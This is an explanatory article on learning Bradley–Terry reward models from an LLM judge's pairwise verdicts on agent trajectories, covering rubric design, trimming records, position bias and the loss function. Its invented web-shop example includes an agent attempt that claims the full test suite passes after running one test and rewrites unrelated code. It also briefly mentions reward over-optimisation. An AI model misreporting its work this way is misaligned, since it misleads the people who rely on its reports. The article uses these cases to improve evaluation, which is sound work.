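# Learning a Bradley–Terry reward model from an LLM judge's pairwise preferences, and measuring its agreement with the judge

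## What is learned, and from what

A reward model is a trained model that reads a piece of work by an AI system and returns a score for its quality. Developers use the score to train the system further or to pick the best of several attempts at a task. Nobody can write down the correct score for a long piece of work, so reward models usually learn from judgments about which of two attempts is better. A separate large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, can make these judgments. The attempts can be the work of agents, which are language models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of ranking, relates the judgments to the reward model's scores.

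Take an invented bug. A web shop lists a customer's past orders twenty to a page, and a customer with exactly forty orders sees a third page with nothing on it. A coding agent tries twice to repair this. In attempt A it writes a test that reproduces the empty page, corrects the rounding in the line that counts the pages, runs the full test suite and reports the result. In attempt B it corrects the same line, goes on to rewrite the neighbouring function that sorts the orders, and runs a single test. Its closing message nevertheless states that the whole suite passes. A judge receives both records, together with four written criteria:

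1. The change removes the reported fault.
2. The agent tested the change.
3. The change leaves unrelated code alone.
4. The closing message matches the tool outputs.

The judge answers that A is better, because B breaks the last two.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, actions, tool outputs and final result. If the shop's owner had joined in and asked for thirty orders per page after the bug was fixed, the record would be a session, which is a trajectory that includes a user's turns and may cover several requests. The judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade trajectories, and the four criteria are its rubric. A preference label is the judge's recorded verdict, which is first better, second better or tie.

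*ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses a prompt of this shape. It gives the judge a question, two trajectories and one criterion, with descriptions of a high-scoring and a low-scoring response. The judge outputs a win, a tie or a loss. The right criteria depend on the task. For a debugging agent, *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) names correctness and error handling, and rejects fluency and safety. The four lines above do not cover error handling.

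Developers then train the reward model on thousands of preference labels from many tasks. Once trained, it scores one trajectory at a time, and might return 1.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction, which replaces the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces a single number. Researchers use the term "reward model" loosely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge itself as a "generative" reward model, meaning one whose reward a program extracts from generated text.

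### The Bradley–Terry model and its two uses

In words, the model assumes that the probability of the judge preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score. The logistic function, written σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives one half at zero and climbs towards 1 as the gap grows. In symbols, with r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

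If two trajectories score 1.9 and 0.5, the gap is 1.4 and the probability is about 0.80, so the judge should prefer the higher-scored trajectory in about four out of five pairs with that gap. Adding ten to both scores would not change this probability, and as Liu and colleagues point out, only differences between scores are identifiable from comparisons. A score of 1.9 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores from the same reward model.

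The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, which makes the assumption stronger than it looks. Suppose a third attempt, C, scores −0.2. The odds are then about 4 to 1 for A over B and about 2 to 1 for B over C, so the odds for A over C must be their product, about 8 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that this multiplication rule, the transitivity of odds, is enough to derive the model. A real judge's verdicts may not follow the rule.

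Statisticians first used the Bradley–Terry model to rank a fixed set of things. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the late 1920s for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to sensory testing, where judging a few samples at a time makes evaluation easier and limits fatigue. In one example from the 1952 paper, two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. Pork from the first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first taster and seven of ten with the second. The fitted worths therefore depend on the taster as much as on the pork. On a scale where the worths of the three diets add up to 1, the first diet's worth was 0.05 when fitted to the first taster's verdicts and 0.53 when fitted to the second's.

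A fit like this, which gives each compared item its own free score, is called an item-wise fit. Agent developers still use it. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), an LLM judge compares the outputs of each pair of agent systems on every shared task, in both orders. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the systems from their wins. This works well for a handful of systems, but it can't score a system outside the comparisons, just as the pork data can't be used to score a fourth diet. That is a serious limitation for trajectories, because almost every trajectory a developer wants to score is new.

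A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. Training adjusts the language model's weights, rather than the individual scores directly, until the gaps between scores fit the labels. *CodeScaler* (2026) applies the formula to pairs of solutions to the same programming problem, and the trained model can then score a solution that has never been compared with another. The reward models in *Codifying the Judge* (2026) have only three billion parameters and learn from 20,000 labelled pairs.

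In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to train agents. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They then fitted a reward function to the contractors' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and the agents learned complex tasks with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

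Five years later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to label comparisons for harmlessness. For each comparison, they gave the model two answers and one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as a soft label. A soft label might put 0.8 on the first answer, where a hard label would put 1. They then trained a single preference model (their name for a reward model) on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The preference model can score any one answer by itself.

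### Why not ask the judge every time

The most obvious reason to train a reward model to imitate the judge, when the judge can already compare any two trajectories, is to save money and time. Christiano and colleagues ruled out using human feedback directly as the reward because reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, can require thousands of hours of experience. A language model costs far less than a contractor, but the cost becomes significant again at scale.

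*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompted judge with a "decision model", which answers yes/no questions with only a probability. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per thousand items, with a median wait of 7 to 10 seconds. The decision model cost between $0.06 and $0.73, with a wait of about 0.3 seconds. These figures are only a rough guide to how a Bradley–Terry reward model would compare, because as far as its users know, the decision model was not trained that way on a judge's preferences. The tasks also differed slightly, since the judge named the earliest wrong step in a record while the decision model scored every step. Even after substantial correction for these differences, writing a verdict would still cost more and take longer than returning a number.

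The number of comparisons also grows quadratically with the number of attempts being compared. Many training methods sample a group of attempts at each task and reinforce the better ones. *Think Before You Score* (2026) explains that for G attempts, a scorer needs G evaluations, while a judge that compares every pair needs G(G − 1)/2, or twice that to see each pair in both orders. With eight attempts, that is 8 evaluations against 28. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models for long-form writing, reports that comparing every pair took 28 judge calls per query and 88.59 hours of training. A tournament that skips some of the pairs took 21 calls and 67.77 hours, and the trained model scored 6.03 points higher.

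Some of the comparisons in the full set of pairs are redundant, but if each attempt is compared with only a few others, its reward depends on which ones those happen to be. A reward model scores each attempt on its own. This is convenient in training and more so in best-of-n, where a developer samples n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

Length is a further reason, specific to agents, because a judge comparing two trajectories has to read both at once. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tested judges and scalar reward models on pairs of tool-using trajectories. Beyond about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the judges' accuracy collapsed, while the reward models, which read one trajectory at a time, declined more smoothly. Over the whole benchmark, the best judge reached 69.96% and the best reward model 69.21%, though that reward model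 has 70 billion parameters and so still takes a lot of compute to run.

Some developers use the judge's verdicts directly as the reward instead of training a reward model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a judge with a nine-attribute rubric compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, the anchor, and gave a five-level verdict that served as the reward. Using one comparison per answer keeps the number of judge calls down. The developers had tried scoring answers singly, but the scores fell within about a quarter of the available range. They also had to subtract a penalty for length, because the judge favoured long answers. Direct judging is an alternative where the budget allows it, and the main reason to train a reward model is the volume of answers to be scored.

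The reward model is a cheaper copy of the judge, and it makes errors. It inherits some of them from the judge. If the judge overrates long closing messages, the reward model learns from the labels to overrate them too. Other errors come from training on a limited sample. If the preferred trajectory happens to contain more test runs in most labelled pairs, the reward model may give credit for running tests even when they have nothing to do with the bug, a mistake the judge itself might never make.

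These errors matter most when another model trains against the score. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against their preference model produced answers that were overly harsh or ended with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites earlier work that found reward models of this type to be brittle proxies for the quality of the systems trained on them.

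### Accuracy against what

Reports on reward models usually give an accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gave the better trajectory the higher score. Readers can conclude little from this figure unless they know who or what decided which trajectory was better.

In the web shop example, the reward model scored A higher and the judge preferred A, so the reward model got the pair right by the judge's standard. If the shop's lead developer looks at both patches and prefers B, having wanted that sorting function rewritten for months, the reward model got the pair wrong by the standard of the person the agent works for. A third standard is what happens if both patches go live. A's corrected rounding gives two pages for forty orders, as it should, but zero pages for a customer with no orders, and that customer's page crashes. B's patch kept a minimum of one page. Neither the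 tests nor the rubric covered this case, and by this standard both the reward model and the judge were wrong.

Agreement with the judge, agreement with people and agreement with outcomes are separate quantities, though published work gives them much the same name. The accuracies from Wang and colleagues mainly measure agreement with judges, since panels of three language models scored the trajectories and another judge confirmed which trajectory in each pair was better. People audited a sample, but the audit figures in the main results (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.71 to 0.86) compare two human annotators with each other. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses the developers' own choices as the standard, and automated judges agree with those choices less often than other people do. SWE-RM, a reward model used as a baseline in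 *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), predicts an outcome, namely whether a finished coding trajectory resolves its task.

A training set of judge verdicts can directly support only a measurement of agreement with the judge. Combining that measurement with the judge's rate of agreement with people only loosely bounds the reward model's agreement with people. Suppose there are no ties, the reward model agrees with the judge on 85% of pairs, and the judge agrees with people on 80% of the same pairs. The reward model's agreement with people can then be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 95% if the model disagrees with the judge only on pairs where the judge disagrees with people, and 65% if it disagrees only on pairs where the judge agrees with them.

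## Turning trajectories and a rubric into preference labels

A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts reflects the developer's choices as well as the judge's preferences. The developer decides which trajectories to pair, how much of each record the judge reads, which criteria the rubric includes and which of the judge's answers to keep, and each of these decisions can change the labels.

### Choosing the pairs

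The two trajectories in a pair usually come from the same task. *ARBOR* samples a group of attempts from one query in one environment, so the attempts differ only in what the agent did. If a developer instead compared the repair of the order-history page with an attempt to move the whole shop to a new database, the judge would have to weigh the difficulty of the tasks against the quality of the work, and the rubric has no rule for that. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so with same-task labels alone, the developer can't tell whether a score of 1.9 on one task means better work than 1.5 on another.

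Judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls for eight attempts (28 pairs) and 240 calls for sixteen attempts (120 pairs). ARBOR reduces the number of calls by sorting the attempts by the reward they have already earned from their final answers. The judge then compares only neighbours in this order and some attempts that are far apart, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of attempts. These comparisons have to connect all the attempts, because if there were two groups with no comparison between them, the labels would not show which group is better.

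In theory, labels on close pairs are the most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical information that one label gives about a score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory. This information is 0.25 for evenly matched trajectories and about 0.02 when p is 0.98, because the label then mostly confirms what the reward model already predicts. A judge that chose at random between equally good trajectories would do little harm, since the model assigns each a probability of one half. But on close pairs the judge may favor a trajectory for something irrelevant, such as its length or its place in the order, which would be more harmful.

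In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a set of summaries for which people had recorded a preference and their confidence in it, from 1 to 9. Labels from the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and scores from a reward model trained on AI labels both matched the human preference less often when people were less confident.

They then built three kinds of training pairs. A random pair holds two ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the judge labels it. A contrastive pair holds one answer from a prompt that asks for good work and one from a prompt that asks for bad work. They assumed that these prompts succeeded and labeled the first answer as better. A bridging pair holds an ordinary answer and one of these steered answers, again with an assumed label.

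With the same number of training pairs, reward models built on Llama 3 8B agreed with human labels on harmlessness 65% of the time when trained only on contrastive pairs and 71% when trained only on random pairs. Training on all three kinds of pairs, from easy to hard, gave 77% agreement. For summaries, the figures were 78%, 82% and 89%. On helpfulness, contrastive pairs did slightly better than random ones (77% against 76%), and the full sequence reached 81%.

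The order of training mattered at least as much as the mixture. Lin and colleagues trained language models against these reward models and had GPT-4o compare their answers with the untrained model's. With the easy pairs first, the trained Llama model won 92% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the task. With the same pairs in reverse order, it won 80% to 82%, less than the 85% to 90% it won with random pairs alone.

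Assumed labels save judge calls, but they can be wrong. When GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs, it preferred the supposedly worse answer in 11% to 15% of pairs written by a two-billion-parameter model, and in 1% to 3% of those written by a 32-billion-parameter model. All of these experiments used single answers. In a trajectory, an agent told to work badly might reveal this in its messages, and a reward model could then learn to detect those clues instead of the bad work.

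### Shortening the trajectories

A judge reads both trajectories in one prompt, together with the task and the descriptions of the agent's tools. In Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of tool-using trajectories by Wang and colleagues, records average about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens depending on the type of task. The longest has just under 30,000, and the judges read every record in full. A coding agent that works for hours can produce far more text than fits in the prompt, in which case the developer has to cut some of it.

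Which parts of a trajectory can be cut depends on the rubric. Suppose the web shop's test suite prints thousands of lines, and the developer deletes all tool outputs to save space. The judge can still see the code changes, but it can't check the closing message against the outputs, so attempt B's false statement that the whole suite passes looks as good as A's true one. Deleting outputs can also make an honest agent look like it made things up. The planning rubric of Wang and colleagues gives the lowest score to a trajectory that attributes a fact to a tool when the tool's response doesn't contain it, and an honest agent could get that score if the response was deleted.

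Their rubrics show how much of a record different criteria draw on:

| Question for the judge | What has to survive the cut |
|---|---|
| Did the agent invent a tool result? | Every output that the agent cites |
| Was a repeated call redundant? | The earlier call, its result, and any user request to refresh it |
| Did the agent follow a changed request? | All user turns, in order |
| Did the agent recover sensibly from an error? | The error message and the next call's arguments |
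| Did the agent refuse an unsafe request in time? | The tool calls and refusals, in order |

A safer way to shorten a long record is to keep the user turns, tool calls, error messages, final change and closing message, and to trim long outputs from calls that worked. Cutting out the middle is simpler but does badly on most of these records, since errors and changed requests tend to fall there. With a note at each gap, the judge can see that text is missing and won't assume the agent did nothing. Both trajectories in a pair need to be trimmed the same way, or the trimming adds a difference between them.

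A language model can instead summarize each trajectory for the judge. The summary is much shorter and preserves the course of events, but it may repeat the agent's own account. For example, if the summary of B is "fixed the page count, tests pass", it omits the fact that decided the verdict.

### Writing the rubric

Small changes in a criterion's wording can change a label. "The agent tested the change" is true of both A and B, since B ran one test. If the criterion reads "The agent ran every test that the change could affect", B probably fails it.

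Priorities matter more when each trajectory has different faults. Suppose the third attempt, C, finds the faulty line but can't get the project to run, changes nothing and reports this accurately. B meets the first two of the four original criteria and fails the last two, while C does the reverse. A judge that counts criteria will call this a tie. A judge told that a working repair comes first will choose B, and one told that an accurate report comes first will choose C. A more explicit rubric could settle the matter like this:

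> Go through the steps in order and stop at the first one that separates the two records.
> 1. Prefer the record whose closing message agrees with its tool outputs.
> 2. Prefer the record whose final code removes the reported fault.
> 3. Prefer the record that ran more of the tests the change could affect.
> 4. Prefer the record with fewer changes the user did not ask for.
>
> Answer "tie" only if no step separates them.

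Under this rubric, C beats B at step 1, and A beats both. Swapping steps 1 and 2 would reverse only the verdict on B and C. If the last line allowed ties for minor differences, many pairs that only step 4 separates would become ties, and the reward model would learn less about unrequested changes.

Real rubrics contain such choices, which another developer might make differently. In the safety rubric of Wang and colleagues, the worst episode in a trajectory determines its score. Refusing a harmless request scores 2 out of 5, the same as making real progress on a harmful request before refusing it. In their planning rubric, one or two redundant calls lower the score by one point, while any invented tool result lowers it to 1, however good the rest of the work is.

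The layout of the rubric can also sway the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the criteria or the possible scores so that each appears equally often in each position.

An LLM judge doesn't always follow even a clear rubric. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told four open-weight judges to assess only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, to ignore length and order, and to choose a tie if two answers were equally good. When both answers followed every instruction but one had a more confident, wordier or more flattering style, the judges chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

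### From the verdict to a stored label

The judge answers in text, so a program has to extract the verdict. Developers make this easier by asking for a fixed format, such as a letter in double brackets. The program then matches the verdict to the trajectory shown in that position. If the order was random and the program skips this step, about half of the labels are reversed.

Some of the judge's answers contain no verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off or limited their judges' built-in reasoning, partly because it could use up the output limit before the judge gave a verdict. If this happens more often on long or difficult pairs, discarding the failed answers removes those pairs from the training set. It is better to ask the judge again with a higher limit, and the developer should count the failures either way.

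A plain label records only which trajectory won. There are several ways to record more:

- The developer can read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "first" and "second" and store them as a soft label, as Bai and colleagues did. Most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues don't expose these probabilities.
- The developer can ask the judge several times, with some randomness, and store the share of answers. Eight verdicts out of ten for A become 0.8.
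- The judge can give a strength label, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The developer has to decide what number each phrase stands for, and 0.65 and 0.9 would be as defensible as 0.7 and 0.95.

The same scheme can represent a tie with a label of 0.5. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give this label to verdicts of "negligible" difference.

A panel of several judges can also produce soft labels, and its majority vote can be more accurate than any one member. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the labels look more certain than they should. Judges from different developers are therefore better than three copies of one model, though they may also share a bias toward confident prose.

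### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the trajectory in a particular position in the prompt, either first or second. To measure it, the developer shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge then prefers a different trajectory. A judge can flip often without favouring either position overall, so the developer also needs to count how many flips favour each one. Some flips are due to randomness, and repeating the question in the same order would show how often the judge's answer changes by chance.

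Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 judges in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with expert human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
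| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Mean of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Answer order had almost no effect on the best judges' choices, but it could severely bias a cheap judge. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when asked the same question again. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, so repeating a question can't replace swapping the order. These figures come from short answers and judges with little or no reasoning, and flip rates on long trajectories may well be higher.

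The direction of the bias differs between judges. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) starts from the common observation that judges prefer the answer shown first. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a preference for the second answer on a set of summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order, it favoured the second position in 794 and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more evenly split, favouring the second position in 68 pairs and the first in 38.

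The reward model reads one trajectory at a time, so it can't learn a preference for the first position, but biased labels can teach it a worse error. If the developer always shows the newer agent's trajectory first and the judge favours the first position, the labels will favour the newer agent, and the reward model will learn to reward whatever distinguishes that agent's trajectories.

Randomising the order breaks this link without extra judge calls, and ARBOR does this with one call per pair. The bias then no longer favours any particular kind of trajectory, but individual labels can still be wrong. If a judge picks the first position regardless of content on 10% of pairs that have a clear winner, about 5% of all the labels will be wrong.

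Averaging both orders takes two calls per pair and gives a label of 0.5 when the verdict flips with the order. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this with 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. Mean agreement with human labels rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. Agreement fell from 48.3% to 45.6% on one benchmark, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. Averaging removed position bias that had been hiding some of the judges' bias towards length.

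A developer can also keep a verdict only if the judge reaches it in both orders, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* does when it counts wins. This gives cleaner labels, but at the mean flip rates above it would discard 10% to 17% of pairs after judging each one twice. Many of the discarded pairs are likely to be close, so the training set shifts towards easy comparisons. Agreement measured on pairs filtered in the same way will also look higher.

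For training, randomising the order is often better than averaging the verdicts from both orders. The usual training loss is linear in the label, so a random order gives the same gradient on average as averaged verdicts, but with more noise. The 56 calls that cover 28 pairs in both orders could instead cover 56 different pairs once each, if there are enough trajectories. A single group of eight attempts has only 28 pairs, so averaging is then a good use of the remaining calls.

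Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) adds a term for display order to the Bradley–Terry model. In the simplest version, the probability of preferring A is σ(r(A) − r(B) + b) when A comes first and σ(r(A) − r(B) − b) when it comes second. Training fits b along with the scores, and the final reward model uses only r. This works only if display order varies independently of quality, and using a single b assumes that the bias is equally strong on every pair.

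*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also adds a term for wordiness. Across fifteen judges, the preference for wordy answers was strong in the cheap ones and absent in the most capable ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length in any of their 21 judges, including the cheap ones. The two studies probably disagree because they used different measures and materials, and their disagreement means a developer has to test the chosen judge on the trajectories at hand.

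Careful labelling can improve a reward model considerably. Lin and colleagues compared labels that followed the recipe of *Constitutional AI* with labels from a judge that reasoned before answering and saw each pair of responses in both orders. Reward models built on Llama 3 8B agreed with people 57% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on summaries when trained on the first set of labels, and 71% and 82% when trained on the second. The two recipes differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from swapping the order.

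### Comparing two trajectories or scoring each alone

A judge can also score each trajectory by itself, say from 1 to 7, and a program can derive a preference from the scores of two trajectories. Unlike pairwise judging, this absolute judging has no position bias between trajectories, and it needs only one call per trajectory.

Tripathi and colleagues make a good case for deriving preferences from absolute scores. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers, recorded which answer each judge preferred, and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. This flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of preferences derived from absolute scores. In the experiment where both answers followed every formatting instruction, the absolute scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, but the pairwise judges almost always picked a winner.

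This stability could be partly because a judge that gives most answers the same score has few preferences to flip. Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They took an answer that broke one or two of three instructions and made it more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at preferring the answer that broke none, while absolute scores identified it about as well as before. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, and stronger judges may be harder to distract. Tripathi and colleagues also left reasoning before the verdict to future work.

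There is also evidence for pairwise judging. To score how strongly options such as films and wines show a given quality, Wojtowicz and colleagues tried both asking a language model for each score directly and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to its pairwise comparisons. They found that the comparisons consistently gave better ratings, but published no figures for the difference. Scores given one at a time also tend to bunch together, as the developers of the Beam model found. If two trajectories both earn a 4, the reward model has only a tie to learn from, even if one is visibly better side by side.

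Whether absolute or pairwise judging works better depends on the rubric. If the rubric covers facts that a judge can check within one record, such as whether the agent invented a test result, absolute judging works nearly as well, and irrelevant details are less likely to sway the judge. Pairwise judging is more useful when the trajectories pass the same checks and differ in degree. The two methods can also be combined by using absolute scores to select promising pairs with little compute, then having a pairwise judge confirm which trajectory in each pair is better.

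### Plan-RewardBench

Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench in this combined way. It contains 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories, covering planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks for which the available tools are irrelevant or insufficient. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by a range of models. The rest have deliberately inserted faults, such as an ignored budget or a failed call repeated without change. Many of these are small edits to good trajectories, so that a judge can't reject them on style alone.

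Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 under the rubric for its task type, and the median became its score. Cases were reviewed again if the scores differed by two points or more, the judges disagreed about a critical fault, or candidates tied, and Wang and colleagues discarded whatever remained unclear. They then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones, including near misses only one point apart, and kept only the pairs in which a separate pairwise judgment also favored the higher-scoring trajectory.

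The appendix lists only two models for all of this judging, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Two of the three votes may therefore come from the same model, and the pairwise check isn't fully independent of the scores it is meant to confirm.

In a human audit of 291 of the pairs, two annotators separately chose the better trajectory, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The two annotators' kappa was 0.86 on refusals, 0.81 on irrelevant tools, 0.75 on error recovery and 0.71 on planning, so people can apply the rubrics fairly consistently.

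The overall scores of the best judge and the best scalar reward model differ by less than a point, but results vary widely by type of task. On refusals, general-purpose judges scored between 41% and 85%, while the scalar reward models scored between 49% and 59%, close to guessing. On error recovery, the best reward model scored 75.4% and the best judge 74.9%, perhaps because error messages are easy to recognise in the text. No model reached 70% on the hard multi-turn planning tasks. The highest scores on refusals and irrelevant tools belong to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are closely related to the two labelling models. Similar preferences could explain those scores, but the same two models did worse than guessing on the hard multi-turn planning tasks.

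The effect of length depends on how one measures it. No single record in the benchmark reaches the 32,000 tokens beyond which the judges' accuracy collapsed, so those inputs must be pairs counted together, and there can't be many of them. By number of turns, the judges hold up better (accuracy in per cent):

| Turns | LLM judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
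| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

A trajectory can have many turns but few tokens if its tool outputs are short. High token counts seem to hurt the judges most, while long sequences of turns are harder for the reward models. Tasks with irrelevant tools are mostly very short, so the rows also contain different mixtures of tasks, and the differences between rows don't reflect length alone.

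The judges' mistakes follow patterns that would carry over into training labels. They often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent changed nothing, and for completing the user's original plan after the user had changed it. In long trajectories, a run of helpful turns could outweigh an unsafe act at the end. A developer who finds such a pattern in a sample of verdicts can add a rule against it to the rubric and relabel the sample before paying to label the full set.

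## Fitting one score to many comparisons

Training turns preference labels into scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the current scores fit the labels.

### The loss and its gradient

Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers A with probability σ(d) and B with probability 1 − σ(d). Good scores make the recorded verdicts probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of all these probabilities into a sum, and one pair with label q contributes

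L = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

Here q is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if it preferred B, and between 0 and 1 for a soft label. With a hard label, only one term remains, and the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), the form most papers print.

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome. If the score is a weighted sum of a few named features, the gap is the same weighted sum of the feature differences, so fitting the scores is logistic regression on those differences, without an intercept. In the web shop example, the fitted weights might be 0.9 for an accurate closing message and −0.5 for each unrelated function rewritten. A and B differ by one on each feature, so their gap is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Anything the two trajectories share, such as the task, cancels out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*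 (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this linear version to 1973. A modern reward model uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum and keeps the same loss.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is simply the predicted probability minus the label:

dL/dd = σ(d) − q

For a network with weights θ, the gradient is (σ(d) − q) × (∇r(A) − ∇r(B)), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. If the judge preferred A and the model scores the two equally, the slope σ(d) − q is −0.5. It is about −0.05 if A is already three points ahead, and about −0.95 if A is three points behind. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong.

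The slope is zero where σ(d) = q, which means that the best gap for a soft label is

d = log(q / (1 − q))

The loss is convex in d, so there is no other minimum. A label of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of log 4, or 1.39, and a label of 0.5 to a gap of zero. The loss isn't zero even at the best gap. For q = 0.8 it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, so the training loss may look high even when the model fits an undecided judge's labels perfectly.

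### A worked fit

Suppose a judge compares attempts A, B and C ten times per pair. A beats B in 8 of 10 verdicts, B beats C in 7, and A beats C in 9. Taken separately, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.386, 0.847 and 2.197. But the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.233, so no set of scores reproduces all three rates exactly.

Minimising the total loss gives the best compromise. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that each attempt's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. A won 17 comparisons, B won 9 and C won 4. With C's score fixed at 0, the solution is 0.84 for B and 2.22 for A.

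| Pair | Observed rate | Best gap for this pair alone | Fitted gap | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.386 | 1.376 | 79.8% |
| B over C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.839 | 69.8% |
| A over C | 90% | 2.197 | 2.215 | 90.2% |

The fit is close because the invented rates nearly follow the rule that odds multiply. Multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by 7 to 3 gives 9.3 to 1, and the observed odds are 9 to 1. The scores are still imprecise despite the close fit. If the thirty verdicts are independent, the standard error of the gap between B and C is about 0.61, so the data are only weak evidence that B is better.

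This fit was item-wise, meaning each trajectory had its own separately adjustable score. A reward model minimises the same loss but computes all its scores from the same weights, so raising A's score also changes the scores of every trajectory that resembles A. The reward model will usually fit these three rates less well.

### The scale of the scores

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Developers can set it by subtracting the average score over a reference set or by adding a small penalty on the squared scores.

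The size of the gap between two scores carries information as long as the verdicts sometimes conflict. If A beats B ten times out of ten, q is 1 and the best-fitting gap, log(q / (1 − q)), is infinite. The loss falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and never reaches a minimum. The same can happen across a whole training set. Once the model scores every winner above its loser, doubling all the scores always lowers the loss. A large network can often reach this point even with noisy labels, because most pairs appear only once and it can memorise them.

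Regularisation stops the gap from growing without limit by penalising extreme values. With a penalty of (λ/2)d² on a hard-labelled pair, the best gap is 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. The same verdict can therefore give a probability of 84% or 97%, depending on the developer's choice of λ. Weight decay limits the gap less directly, by penalising the network's weights. Label smoothing replaces each label of 1 with a value such as 0.95, which caps the best gap at 2.94.

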